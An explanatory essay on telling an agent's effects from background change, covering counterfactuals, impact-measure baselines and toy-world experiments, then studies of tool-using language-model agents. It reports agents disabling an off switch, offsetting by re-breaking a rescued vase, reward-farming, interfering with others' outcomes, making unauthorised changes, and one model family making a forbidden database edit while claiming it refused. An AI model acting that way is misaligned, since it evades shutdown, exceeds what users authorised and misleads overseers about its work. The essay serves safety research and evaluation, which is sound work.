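# Telling what an agent caused from what would have happened anyway

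## The problem and the tools needed to state it

Causal attribution means working out which events brought about an outcome. It is hardest when the surroundings change on their own, because some of what follows an agent's action would have happened without it. Courts face this problem when someone falls ill after taking a drug, and doctors face it when a patient recovers after treatment. People who build artificial agents face it too, because they want to penalise or audit what a system does without holding it responsible for everything that happens around it.

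A cleaning robot works for an hour in a room with a vase on a shelf, while a cat wanders about and wind comes in through an open window. By the end, the vase is in pieces on the floor. Comparing the room before and after shows that the vase broke, but not whether the robot, the cat or the wind knocked it down. If the robot loses points for every difference, it is penalized for what the cat and the wind do as well as for what it does itself. It can also avoid losing points by shutting the cat out and closing the window, which nobody asked it to do. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes how an agent that loses reward for the distance between the present state and the initial one will resist "any other source of change", including the actions of other agents.

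The obvious fix is to compare the actual room with the room as it would have been without the robot's actions, and to penalize the robot only for the difference. If the cat was about to jump onto the shelf and break the vase anyway, the vase is broken in both rooms and the robot gets no penalty for it. Changes that happen without the robot's action, including those the cat causes, are called background dynamics. The state or course of events used for comparison is the baseline. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, call it a "default world" and add that an agent also needs a measure of how far two worlds differ and a model that predicts the effects of its actions. The designer could choose as the baseline the room at the start, the room after an hour of robot inactivity, or the room after a single skipped action, and the choice makes a large difference to what the robot is penalized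 for.

### Agents, states and actions

In this literature, an agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. The surroundings are its environment, and a state is a description of the environment at one moment, such as where the robot and the cat are and whether the vase is still standing. At each time step the agent acts, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the step. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) defines the standard formal version, the Markov decision process (MDP), as a tuple {S, A, T, R} of states, actions, a transition function and a reward function. The transition function gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action alone, so earlier history matters only through its effect on the current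 state and action.

The no-op is the action of doing nothing for one time step. Many baselines are sequences of no-ops, which seems harmless for a robot on an empty floor. But Amodei and colleagues point out that a robot carrying a heavy box does not become passive by suddenly stopping. In such cases, one can instead use a default action as the comparison, meaning whatever counts as normal conduct in the situation.

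With these terms in place, the repair for the vase fits on one line. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write the general form of an impact measure, a penalty on how far an agent changes its environment beyond what its task needs, roughly as

R(s) = R_spec(s) − λ · d(s, b)

Here s is the actual state, R_spec is the reward the designer wrote down, b is the baseline state, d is the deviation measure (how far s lies from b), and λ ≥ 0 sets how heavily deviation is penalized. The formula accounts for the cat and the wind through b. If b already contains the broken vase, d is zero for the vase and the robot receives no penalty. When b describes a course of events that did not happen, nobody can observe it, so it has to be computed.

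### Structural causal models and the but-for test

The usual tool for stating the problem is the structural causal model, a set of equations that each determine one variable from its direct causes and a noise term. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) uses the example of a forest fire. L is 1 if lightning strikes, MD is 1 if an arsonist drops a match, and FF is 1 if the forest burns. If either lightning or a match is enough to start the fire, FF = max(L, MD). If the wood is so wet that it takes both, FF = min(L, MD). The equals sign works in one direction, like assignment in a programming language. Dropping a match can start a fire, but a fire started by a volcano doesn't make the arsonist drop a match.

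The noise terms represent whatever the modeller leaves unexplained, such as the weather or the arsonist's mood. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) formally defines the value of each variable as xᵢ := fᵢ(paᵢ, eᵢ), where paᵢ are the variable's direct causes in the model and eᵢ is its noise. The functions are deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the noise, and only one history is possible once the noise values are set.

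An intervention replaces the equation for one variable with a constant and leaves the other equations alone. For example, do(MD = 0) replaces "the arsonist does whatever his mood dictates" with "no match falls". A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in this particular history if something had been different. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) sets out the standard reading, in which the actual and hypothetical histories share their background conditions and only the mechanism under intervention changes. In the vase example, the hypothetical history has the same cat in the same temper and the same gust at 3:40, but the robot stays still.

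Lawyers used a version of this idea long before anyone wrote the equations. Under the but-for test, an act caused an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes this as by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American tort and criminal law, and attributes its appeal to the idea that responsibility should depend on whether the bad result would have happened anyway. In *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court said the test directs us to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome ...". The Court also noted that an event often has several but-for causes. For example, a collision may depend both on one driver running a red light and on the other failing to signal a turn. So even if the robot was a but-for cause of the breakage, the wind may have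 been one too.

The test has a well-known weakness in cases of preemption, where a backup cause would have done the same damage if the actual cause had not. Handling these cases requires a more complex test, but this one is a good first pass for most ordinary cases.

### One counterfactual, worked through

*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, has an example small enough to work out by hand. Each morning a driver tosses a coin to choose between route 0 and route 1. On half of all days traffic is bad and both routes jam. On the other days a route jams only if it has an accident, which happens with probability 1/2, independently for each route. This morning the driver took route 1 and hit a jam. Would route 0 have been clear?

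On mornings in general, the probability that route 0 is clear is 1/4, because the day must be good (1/2) and route 0 must have no accident (1/2). That figure is wrong for this morning because it ignores the jam, which is evidence about what kind of day it was.

Step one, abduction, is to infer the noise from what the driver saw. Before the trip, four combinations were equally likely: good or bad day, accident or no accident on route 1. The jam rules out a good day with no accident. The other three remain equally likely, and two of them are bad days, so the probability of a good day drops from 1/2 to 1/3. The jam carries no information about accidents on route 0, so their probability stays at 1/2. Step two, action, is to set the route to 0 and change nothing else. Step three, prediction, is to run the equations again with the updated noise, which gives 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.

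In but-for terms, there is one chance in six that the choice of route caused this morning's delay, and five in six that the driver would have sat in traffic regardless. Statisticians call this quantity the probability of necessity. Richens and colleagues write it, for a cause X and an outcome Y that both occurred, as

PN = P(Y would be false had X been false | X true, Y true)

Everything to the right of the bar is the evidence that abduction uses. Without it, the calculation reverts to 1/4. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) makes the general point that when the abduction step uses no evidence, the three-step procedure returns the effect of an intervention. That effect is an average over all the histories the model allows, whereas the question was about the history that took place.

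This mistake is easy to make at scale. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) examines driving world models, which generate video of what a car's camera would see under a given manoeuvre. Developers often present these models as counterfactual simulators. Suppose the recorded drive shows another car coming out of a side street, and we want to know what the camera would have filmed had the driver accelerated. The models receive the footage from before the other car appeared, plus the new manoeuvre, and they tend to produce a fluent video of an empty street.

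To measure this, the researchers ran 186 cases in a driving simulator, where they could replay the same world under the alternative manoeuvre. They scored each prediction by how closely it resembled the true replay, on a scale where 0 matches a run in which the event never happened and 1 matches the replay. Two models scored between 0.24 and 0.38 overall. When the researchers gave them the later footage, the scores rose to between 0.64 and 0.70. Part of that gain comes from their method, which copies pixels of the observed car into the new view, but those pixels are the evidence the models had been missing. The test is also fairly easy, since it covers about a second of driving and the other vehicles follow fixed scripts whatever the first car does.

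### Why transition probabilities are not enough

An accurate Markov decision process gives the probability of every next state after every action. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) notes that these probabilities can be used to predict future states and design policies, but they don't determine what a different action would have led to in an episode that has already run.

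Transition probabilities alone do not determine what would have happened if the robot had acted differently. Suppose the vase breaks with probability 1/2 whether the robot vacuums near the shelf or does nothing. At least two possible worlds fit these probabilities. In the first, a gust arrives half the time and breaks the vase whatever the robot does. In the second, a cat is equally likely to be on the windowsill or the sofa. If it is on the windowsill, the noise of the vacuum startles it into the vase, but it stays put in silence. If it is on the sofa, it walks along the shelf and knocks the vase off unless the noise keeps it away. Now suppose the robot vacuums and the vase breaks. In the first world the vase would have broken anyway, but in the second the cat must have been on the windowsill, so the vase would have survived if the robot had done nothing.

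No number of logged transitions can distinguish these two worlds. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) states the general result that several structural models can represent the same decision process correctly and still give different counterfactual outcomes. Choosing between them requires either knowledge of the mechanism, such as from a camera on the cat, or an assumption. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) notes that the true model is rarely available.

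### Cause, size of effect and blame

"Was it the robot?" can mean at least three things, and people slide between them.

Someone who asks what a robot caused may want to know whether it caused a particular breakage. This is a question about an actual cause, an event that brought about an outcome in one particular history. They may instead want to know how much the robot changed the outcome or its probability, or whether the robot, or whoever deployed it, is to blame.

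*Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) uses a lawsuit to show how much predicting an action's effect differs from finding the cause of a known outcome. More than three thousand women claimed that Pfizer's cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. They had to establish that Lipitor can cause diabetes, and then that it had done so in the individual cases. A woman deciding whether to start the drug needs only the odds of diabetes with it and without it, which good data on similar patients can supply. A woman who took it and has diabetes has nothing left to predict, because both events are known, but she still doesn't know whether the drug caused the diabetes. Dawid and Musio argue that counterfactuals become necessary only for this second question.

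*The Probability of Causation* (2017) uses an aspirin trial to distinguish the size of a drug's effect from the probability that the drug caused one person's recovery. Of 100 people with headaches who took aspirin, 30 recovered, compared with 12 of 100 who took none, so the effect is 18 percentage points. Ann took aspirin and her headache went away. If the two groups were alike, about 12 of the 100 aspirin takers would have recovered without it, so at least 18 of the 30 recoveries were due to the drug. If Ann resembles the people in the trial, the probability that aspirin caused her recovery is therefore at least 60%. It could be as high as 100%, because the trial cannot rule out that aspirin prolonged the headaches of the 12 who would have recovered without it while curing 30 other people.

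The two questions can have different answers. In the traffic example, each route jams on three mornings in four, so choosing route 1 over route 0 has an average effect of zero. There is still a one-in-six chance that the choice caused this morning's delay.

Blame depends on what the agent knew. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines it using degrees of responsibility. When a candidate wins 11–0, no single vote passes the but-for test, yet it seems wrong to say that nobody's vote contributed. The paper therefore sets a voter's degree of responsibility at 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other votes that must change before the outcome depends on that voter. At 11–0, five other votes must switch first, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. At 6–5, each winning voter's responsibility is 1. An agent's degree of blame is the responsibility it should expect to bear,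 given what it knows. Halpern illustrates this with ten marksmen who fire at a prisoner when only one rifle, unknown to them, holds live bullets. The marksman with that rifle caused the death and has responsibility 1, while the other nine have responsibility 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, a doctor whose drug kills a patient may be fully responsible for the death but not to blame if he could not have known of the side effect.

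Designers of artificial agents need to tell what an agent caused from what would have happened anyway because they act on the answer. Penalties shape what an agent learns to do, so penalizing the robot for the cat's accidents teaches it to control the cat. If the robot gets a bonus for every vase still standing at the end of the hour, it is rewarded on calm days even when it did nothing. Choosing the next action requires a forecast of its effects, whereas judging a past action requires a counterfactual, a distinction Naiff and Goel also draw. An audit requires a counterfactual because it has to explain one broken vase in one recorded hour. If the auditors blame the robot when the wind was at fault, the engineers will retrain a robot that was working properly and leave the window open.

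## Three baselines compared on a conveyor belt

In 2018 Alexander Turner proposed an impact measure called whitelisting. The designer lists the kinds of change that objects may undergo, and the agent loses reward for any change not on the list. The penalty applies no matter who makes the change, so the agent has a reason to stop other people from breaking vases. Turner called this fault clinginess. It is serious in a safeguard because the penalty might lead an agent that otherwise behaved well to start policing everyone around it.

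Turner proposed counting only the effects that appear when the agent acts and disappear when it does nothing. This ends the policing but creates another problem, because people react to what an agent does. An agent held responsible only for its own acts can get a person to break the vase for it. If it is also held responsible for people's reactions, it has a reason to control them. Turner came to doubt that any concise formula could avoid this trade-off. Such a formula would have to distinguish an agent that forces someone to break a vase at gunpoint from one that does something innocent, after which someone decides to break a vase.

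Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, found the same fault in other penalties and named it interference. An agent interferes when it stops a background change only because the penalty counts that change against it. To study this, they built two tiny worlds, each with a conveyor belt that keeps moving whatever the agent does. One belt carries sushi to a hungry person, and the other carries a vase towards a fall. In a 2019 revision of the paper, they compared three baselines and three deviation measures in these worlds. The results are still the clearest demonstration of how the choice of baseline changes what an agent does.

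### The penalty and its two parts

At each time step the agent receives

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

This is the general formula for an impact measure applied step by step, with s′ for the baseline state and the weight β in place of λ. The weight lets the agent do some damage when the task is worth it. Krakovna and colleagues contrast an agent that breaks a vase in its path to save a few steps with one that breaks eggs to make an omelette. Both acts are irreversible, but a suitable β makes the penalty larger than the value of the saved steps and smaller than the value of the omelette. A flat ban on irreversible acts would rule out the omelette too.

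The simplest baseline is the starting-state baseline, s′ₜ = s₀. The inaction baseline, sₜ⁽⁰⁾, is the state that would hold at time t if the agent had taken the no-op at every step since the start. The stepwise inaction baseline, sₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾, is the state that would hold if the agent had replaced only its last action with the no-op. The superscript gives the time at which the imagined history diverges from the real one.

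The deviation measures rest on reachability, which expresses how easily the agent can get from state x to state y:

R(x; y) = max over policies π of E[γᵣ^N]

N is the number of steps that policy π needs to get from x to y, and γᵣ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γᵣ = 0.99, reachability is about 0.95 for a state five steps away and 0 for a state the agent can never reach. With γᵣ = 1, R is the highest probability that any policy gives of ever getting from x to y.

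Unreachability asks only how hard it is to get back to the baseline state:

d_UR(sₜ; s′ₜ) = 1 − R(sₜ; s′ₜ)

Relative reachability looks at every state s in the set of states S. It averages the losses in reachability, compared with what the agent could have reached from the baseline:

d_RR(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) Σₛ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

Attainable utility, which Turner and colleagues introduced in 2019, replaces "how well could the agent reach this state?" with "how well could the agent do at this goal?" It uses a set ℛ of auxiliary reward functions, where V_r(s) is the most reward of type r that the agent could collect starting from s:

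d_AU(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|ℛ|) Σᵣ |V_r(s′ₜ) − V_r(sₜ)|

If each auxiliary reward pays 1 for being in one particular state, attainable utility is close to relative reachability. But relative reachability ignores gains, because its max replaces negative numbers with zero, while attainable utility takes the absolute value and so counts gains as well as losses. Either measure could use either rule, and Krakovna and colleagues tried both. Naiff and Goel give a normalised version of attainable utility, in which the designer divides the summed differences by the total attainable value under the no-op so that the penalty does not depend on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

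A room with two vases shows why the longer formulas are useful. There are four states: both vases intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. Take the state with both vases intact as the baseline and leave out discounting. If the agent breaks the first vase, it can never return to the baseline, so unreachability is 1. Unreachability is still 1 if it breaks both, so an agent that has broken one vase has no further reason to spare the other. Relative reachability is 2/4 after the first vase breaks, because the agent can no longer reach the state with both intact or the state with only the second broken. It rises to 3/4 after both break.

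Designers can combine any baseline with any deviation measure, but it helps to consider the two separately because they go wrong in different ways. The baseline determines which changes the agent is penalized for, and the measure determines the size of each penalty. In a third test world, an agent has to push a box out of its way. The short route jams the box into a corner permanently, while a slightly longer route leaves it movable. Either way, the agent ends up on the far side of the box and cannot restore the original arrangement, so unreachability is 1 for both routes, and changing the baseline doesn't fix that. A finer measure also doesn't help if the baseline penalizes the agent for something another person did, such as eating lunch.

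### Why the agent takes the sushi

In the sushi world, the belt moves one square to the right after every action, and the person at the far end eats the dish when it arrives. The agent earns 50 for reaching a goal square, which ends the episode. It can walk there without touching the dish, or step onto the dish's square and knock the dish off the belt. Both routes take the same number of steps and earn the same reward, so the agent's choice between them depends only on the penalty.

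A belt two squares long is enough to show the arithmetic. If we ignore the agent's position, there are four possible conditions for the dish: on the first square, on the last square, off the belt, or eaten. If the agent does nothing, the dish goes from the first square to the last and then to the person. The agent can take the dish off only from the first square and can then put it back only on the last. The deviation measure is relative reachability with γᵣ = 0.99.

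Under the starting-state baseline, the reference state always has the dish on the first square, from which the agent can bring about all four conditions. If the agent leaves the dish alone, the dish is on the last square after one step, and the agent can neither return it to the first square nor take it off the belt. The penalty is (1 + 0.99)/4, or about 0.50. After the second step the person has eaten, so "on the last square" is also out of reach, and the penalty rises to (1 + 0.99 + 0.99)/4, about 0.75, and stays there. If the agent instead seizes the dish at the first step, it can still put the dish back and let the person eat, so it has lost only the condition "on the first square". The penalty is 0.25 and never rises. Seizing the dish therefore incurs a smaller penalty than leaving it alone for any positive β.

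The inaction baseline removes this incentive. In the imagined history the person eats on schedule, so an agent that leaves the dish alone matches the baseline and receives no penalty. Seizing the dish now incurs a penalty of about 0.005 per step, because the agent would need two steps to reach the "eaten" condition that already holds in the baseline. The stepwise baseline also gives no penalty for leaving the dish alone, since skipping the agent's last action would not have stopped the belt.

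### Why the agent puts the vase back

In the vase world, the object breaks when it reaches the end of the belt, and the agent earns 50 for taking it off. The designers want the agent to take the vase off and leave it off. The mechanics are much the same as in the restaurant, and the starting-state baseline still gives the agent a reason to keep objects from reaching the end of the belt. Doing that in the restaurant was theft, but here it saves the vase. None of the deviation measures contains information about whether people want the object to reach the end.

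The inaction baseline fails in this world. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so the baseline soon contains a broken vase. An agent that rescues the vase differs from that baseline at every later step and is penalized each time. Each penalty is small, since it takes only two steps to put the vase back and let it fall, but the penalties add up. Once the agent has collected its reward of 50, it can stop them by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break, as it does in the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

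The table shows both behaviours on the two-square belt, with "broken" in place of "eaten". The agent takes the vase off the belt at step 1, then either stays where it is or puts the vase back at step 2. If the agent puts it back, the vase breaks at step 3. The figures are relative reachability with γᵣ = 0.99, before multiplying by β, and the totals assume 20 steps.

| Baseline | Behaviour | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Each later step | Total |
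|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Take off and stay | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 5.00 |
| Starting state | Take off and put back | 0.250 | 0.498 | 0.745 | 0.745 | 14.16 |
| Inaction | Take off and stay | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.10 |
| Inaction | Take off and put back | 0.005 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0 | 0.0075 |
| Stepwise inaction | Take off and stay | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.005 |
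| Stepwise inaction | Take off and put back | 0.005 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 | 0.255 |

With β = 100, the inaction baseline costs the agent about 10 points for staying put and less than 1 for destroying the vase it has just saved. The stepwise baseline reverses the order. It charges for the rescue once, at the step that earned the reward. From then on the reference is a vase that sits safely off the belt, and putting it back counts as a new effect. (The paper's version adds inaction rollouts, which simulate what follows from each state if the agent does nothing more, to catch effects that arrive later. The ordering here stays the same.)

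In this world, though, offsetting depends on the measure as well as the inaction baseline. If γᵣ = 1, both inaction rows fall to zero, because the agent can still reach the broken vase from the rescued one, and without discounting the two-step delay adds no penalty. If the measure counts gains as well as losses, the incentive to offset returns even without discounting, because the rescued vase gives the agent options that the broken one would not.

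### What the learning agents did

Krakovna and colleagues tested the combinations with tabular Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a table of the long-run reward it expects from each action in each state and updates the table with experience. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes. It began by acting at random, explored less and less over the first 9,000 episodes, and followed its table for the last 1,000. A perfect model of the world supplied the outcomes of the no-ops. For each penalty, the researchers tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept whichever performed best.

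The scores are averages over 20 random seeds, scaled so that 1 means the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one, such as taking the sushi or breaking the vase. The agent never saw these scores, which measured what the designers wanted rather than what the reward function rewarded.

| Baseline | Measures that led to interference (sushi) | Measures that led to offsetting (vase) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Relative reachability and attainable utility | None |
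| Inaction | None | Discounted unreachability, discounted relative reachability, and every version that counts gains as well as losses |
| Stepwise inaction | None | None |

Relative reachability and attainable utility scored 0 on the sushi with the starting-state baseline. With the inaction baseline, discounted unreachability and discounted relative reachability scored 0 on the vase, while undiscounted unreachability avoided offsetting, as did undiscounted relative reachability when it counted only losses. Discounted attainable utility that counted only losses sometimes avoided offsetting, which the researchers attributed to training that had not settled.

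An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 on the sushi and 0.98 on the vase. It had no reason to take the sushi, so it usually walked past, and it had no reason to put the vase back. In both worlds, the penalty itself caused the behaviour that the designers wanted to avoid. The penalty was not simply set too high, since the starting-state agents still took the sushi even though the researchers had picked the best β for each agent.

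The box world shows why designers would still want a penalty. The agent scored 0 there without a penalty and also with the unreachability penalty under every baseline, while relative reachability and attainable utility scored close to 1 under every baseline. Across the three worlds, relative reachability and attainable utility did best with the stepwise baseline. Undiscounted relative reachability with the inaction baseline did equally well, but it ignored any effect the agent could reverse.

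Counting only losses can lead an agent to disable its off switch. In another world, the switch would end the episode before the agent reached its goal unless the agent disabled it. With the inaction baseline, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility disabled the switch when the measure counted only losses and left it alone when the measure counted every difference. But counting every difference also made the agent put the vase back.

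### The penalty that could not rise

One cell of the sushi results looks wrong. The agent did not take the dish when penalized for unreachability of the starting state, even though that penalty is the crudest in the comparison and the most plainly aimed at keeping things as they were.

The belt carries the dish away from its first position, and the agent cannot restore the original arrangement. The reachability of the starting state is therefore 0 whether the agent seizes the dish or walks past it, so the penalty is 1 − 0 = 1, its maximum, on both routes. The routes are equally long, so subtracting the same amount at every step favours neither, and the agent behaves as if it had no penalty.

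Krakovna made the same point in 2021 on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, where she called the result an artefact of the toy world and said she would have expected this penalty to cause interference. The two-square belt supports her view. If the agent could return a seized dish to the first square, the penalty would be 0.01 per step for seizing it and 1 for leaving it, so the agent would take the sushi. The same interference should occur wherever background changes are irreversible but the agent can prevent them. Unreachability's pass in the sushi world is therefore no evidence that it can handle background dynamics.

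### How far the belts can be trusted

These worlds are deterministic, and the programmer knows exactly what each no-op would do. There is no hidden noise to infer, which removes most of the difficulty of computing a counterfactual. Krakovna and colleagues called their results a proof of concept and noted that exact relative reachability, which compares every pair of states, is not feasible in much larger worlds.

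In the first version of the vase world, Krakovna told AXRP, the agent kept putting the vase back on the belt and taking it off again to collect the reward each time. She stopped this with what she called a hack: once the agent returns the vase to the belt, the vase is ahead of it and the agent can never catch up. By 2021 she thought the reward was also partly to blame for the offsetting. The agent gets it once for rescuing the vase and gets nothing for keeping the vase intact, which is the point of the task. Rewarding the agent for every step on which the vase is intact would remove the incentive to break it.

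Her interviewer, Daniel Filan, doubted that this repair would work for larger tasks. An agent that develops a cure for cancer changes the world mainly through what people do with the extra years, and a designer cannot list all of that in a reward function. If the designer leaves it out, an inaction baseline treats those years as a deviation, because the patients would have died without the agent. Krakovna agreed that this was hard and had no good answer. The objection seems right to methodologists who have tried to write down what a task is for, and it means that offsetting is not limited to the vase example and its poorly designed reward.

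She had also changed her mind about the stepwise baseline, which had done best in the 2019 comparison, because it discourages an agent from cleaning up after itself. The paper had already noted a different weakness. If a car is on a winding road, doing nothing at almost any moment leads to a crash. The crash would have spilled any coffee in the car anyway, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling it. Following the road would be a better default than doing nothing, but that default is specific to driving, and nobody had a general recipe for finding such defaults.

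Some methods use the starting state as a baseline without calling it one. In 2019, Shah and colleagues proposed that an agent could infer what people want from the state of the world when it starts. If a vase stands intact in the middle of a busy room, people have probably been taking care not to knock it over. The inference assumes that people have already arranged the starting state to their liking. Krakovna and colleagues point out that this makes the starting state the baseline, and they expected the method to cause interference in a changing world. For example, an agent might infer that people want to keep an uneaten dish on a belt, although the person at the end of the belt is waiting to eat it.

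### Side effects of agents that use tools

Language-model agents now work directly on databases, mailboxes and files, and several studies in 2026 measured what they change beyond their tasks. The agents' own accounts of these changes are unreliable. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 207 incidents and exploits in which agents harmed files. In 68% of the reports that describe the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Researchers have therefore turned to comparing states or checking actions, and so they again have to choose a baseline.

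*No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) uses a starting-state baseline. It gives each run a fresh copy of a business database and compares the final contents with the original ones. This works because almost nothing in the test environment changes unless the agent changes it. When Khurdi repeated identical runs, only clock timestamps differed, and the comparison skips columns that change on their own. Across 2,128 runs with nine models, no pairing of model and task caused damage every time, so a single clean run proves little. The database comparison also showed that one family of models made a forbidden change while declaring that it had refused. Anyone grading the transcript would have recorded a safe refusal.

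A test world sometimes changes on its own when its designers meant it to stay still. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, ran small models on nine database systems and scored each trial by the difference between the state before and the state after. In one trial on Valkey, a key-value database, the task only required reading, yet every object was gone by the end, and the scorer recorded a total loss. No statement the agent issued could have caused the loss. The authors think the test software most likely restarted the busy server, which came back up with an empty data set.

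That is false blame from a starting-state baseline, like blaming the cleaning robot for what the cat broke. Excluding it lowers the overall figure only from 13.2% of trials to 13.0%, but the error would matter a great deal to anyone auditing that run. Another of the study's errors came from the deviation measure, not the baseline. An agent renamed a table in the ClickHouse database and left every row intact, but the scorer counted the table as lost. The agent had made a change, but the measure overstated it.

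A different approach does without a baseline state. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) presents a benchmark of 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, each with a list of the changes that the user has authorised. Its definition of collateral damage is a subtraction of sets:

collateral damage = changes the agent made − changes the user authorised

A few bookkeeping changes count as authorised by default. If a colleague moves a meeting during the run, the move does not count against the agent because it is not one of the agent's actions. Eleven models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate was 38.8% on ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked the user what they meant. One example was a request to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when Alice had sent two emails with that subject.

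This approach requires someone to write the list for every task, and people disagree about what belongs on it. Human reviewers agreed with the benchmark's judgment on 72 of the 78 changes where they reached a clear majority, but they split on others. If only changes visible outside the workspace count, the overall rate falls by half, to 7.6%. The subtraction also measures whether a change was permitted, not how much harm it did, so a needless internal comment and a confidential email to the wrong client each count as damage.

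In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) place their work in the line of Krakovna's but attach the information to the tools instead. Each tool carries a declaration of whether it only computes, reads, writes, or does something irreversible, and which data it touches. A program can then check a run for irreversible actions taken without the user's consent, repeated writes, and writes to data the agent never looked at, with no separate list for each task. Training on such runs raised one small model's success rate from 53% to 99% on familiar kinds of task, and from 74% to 83% in an online shop it had never seen. The habit of asking before an irreversible action carried over less well, because the model did not see the declarations during training and had tied the habit to particular tool names.

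*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) builds more directly on the attainable-utility penalty. It replaces the auxiliary rewards with scores from several overseers and measures how far each proposed action departs from a default such as doing nothing or deferring.

Checking an agent's actions against a list or a set of declarations avoids blaming it for background changes, but brings back the gap that Turner found in 2018. If an agent sends an email it was allowed to send, and a colleague who reads it deletes the wrong folder, the check doesn't count the deletion against the agent because the colleague did it.

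## An open door and a red light: effects that arrive later

An agent's action often starts a process that continues without further action from the agent. If a robot drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, just as it would be if the robot had held on to it. By the step in which the vase hits the pavement, the robot can no longer save it, so the vase would break even if the robot took a no-op. The stepwise inaction baseline compares only the last action with a no-op, so it shows no difference at either step, and the robot gets no penalty for breaking the vase.

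The stepwise baseline had done best on the conveyor belts, and *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gave a good reason to keep it, which is that other people respond to what an agent does. Suppose someone sees the robot leave the kitchen and goes in to cook. Under the plain inaction baseline, which is what would have happened if the agent had never acted, the dirty pans count as a deviation for the rest of the episode. The stepwise baseline includes the pans, because the person would have cooked whether or not the robot skipped its latest action. Turner and colleagues therefore kept the stepwise baseline and added a way to look ahead.

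### Inaction rollouts

An agent using inaction rollouts calculates the penalty for an action by simulating what happens if it does nothing more, starting from the state the action led to and from the state a no-op would have led to. The dropped vase breaks in the first simulation and survives in the second, so the robot receives the penalty as soon as it lets go.

Turner and colleagues showed how large the error can be without rollouts. In their test, an agent is shut down unless it disables its off switch in one of the first two steps, and the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step on which it is still running. If the agent compares disabling the switch now with a single no-op, the penalty is 1, because it could still disable the switch on the next step. If it compares disabling the switch with being shut down, the penalty is 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at their discount factor of 0.996.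 Their learning agent failed the test because it had no rollouts.

Their planning agents did use rollouts, but compared them at a single later step. Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2019 that this misses anything that happens after that step, and they averaged over the whole rollout instead:

RV(s) = (1 − γ) Σₖ γᵏ V(sₖ)

Here sₖ is the state after k no-ops from s. Let V be 1 while the vase is intact and 0 once it has broken. If the vase lands after n steps, the rollout value is 1 − γⁿ. It would have been 1 if the robot had held on, so letting go lowers the value by γⁿ. With γ = 0.99 and a fall of ten steps, the reduction is about 0.90.

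### The door, step by step

The robot could have kept hold of the vase, but in a harder case the task requires the agent to start the process. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to go to the store. It must open the door to leave the house, and if the door stays open, the wind knocks over a vase inside. The agent can prevent this by closing the door behind it.

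Suppose we use a crude deviation measure, where the penalty is 1 if the vase is broken in the actual course of events but intact in the baseline, and 0 otherwise. With rollouts, we compare how the vase ends up in each. The trip takes three steps: the agent opens the door and goes out, closes the door or leaves it open, and walks to the store. If it leaves the door open, the vase breaks at step 2.

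| Baseline | Path | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise, no rollouts | Leave open | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stepwise, no rollouts | Close | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stepwise, with rollouts | Leave open | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stepwise, with rollouts | Close | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Plain inaction | Leave open | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Plain inaction | Close | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At step 1, the rollout for "open the door, then do nothing" ends with a broken vase and the one for "stay at home" does not, so the agent gets a penalty of 1. It gets this penalty on both paths, even if it is about to close the door, because the rollout simulates the agent doing nothing after opening the door.

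At step 2 the comparison starts from a house whose door is already open. Doing nothing from there leads to a broken vase, so the baseline now includes the breakage, and leaving the door open adds no penalty. The agent has already been penalized for the breakage, and preventing it won't undo that penalty. If closing the door takes any effort, the agent will leave it open. The incentive is worse if the measure counts gains as well as losses, because a saved vase then differs from the broken one in the baseline, and closing the door adds another penalty of 1.

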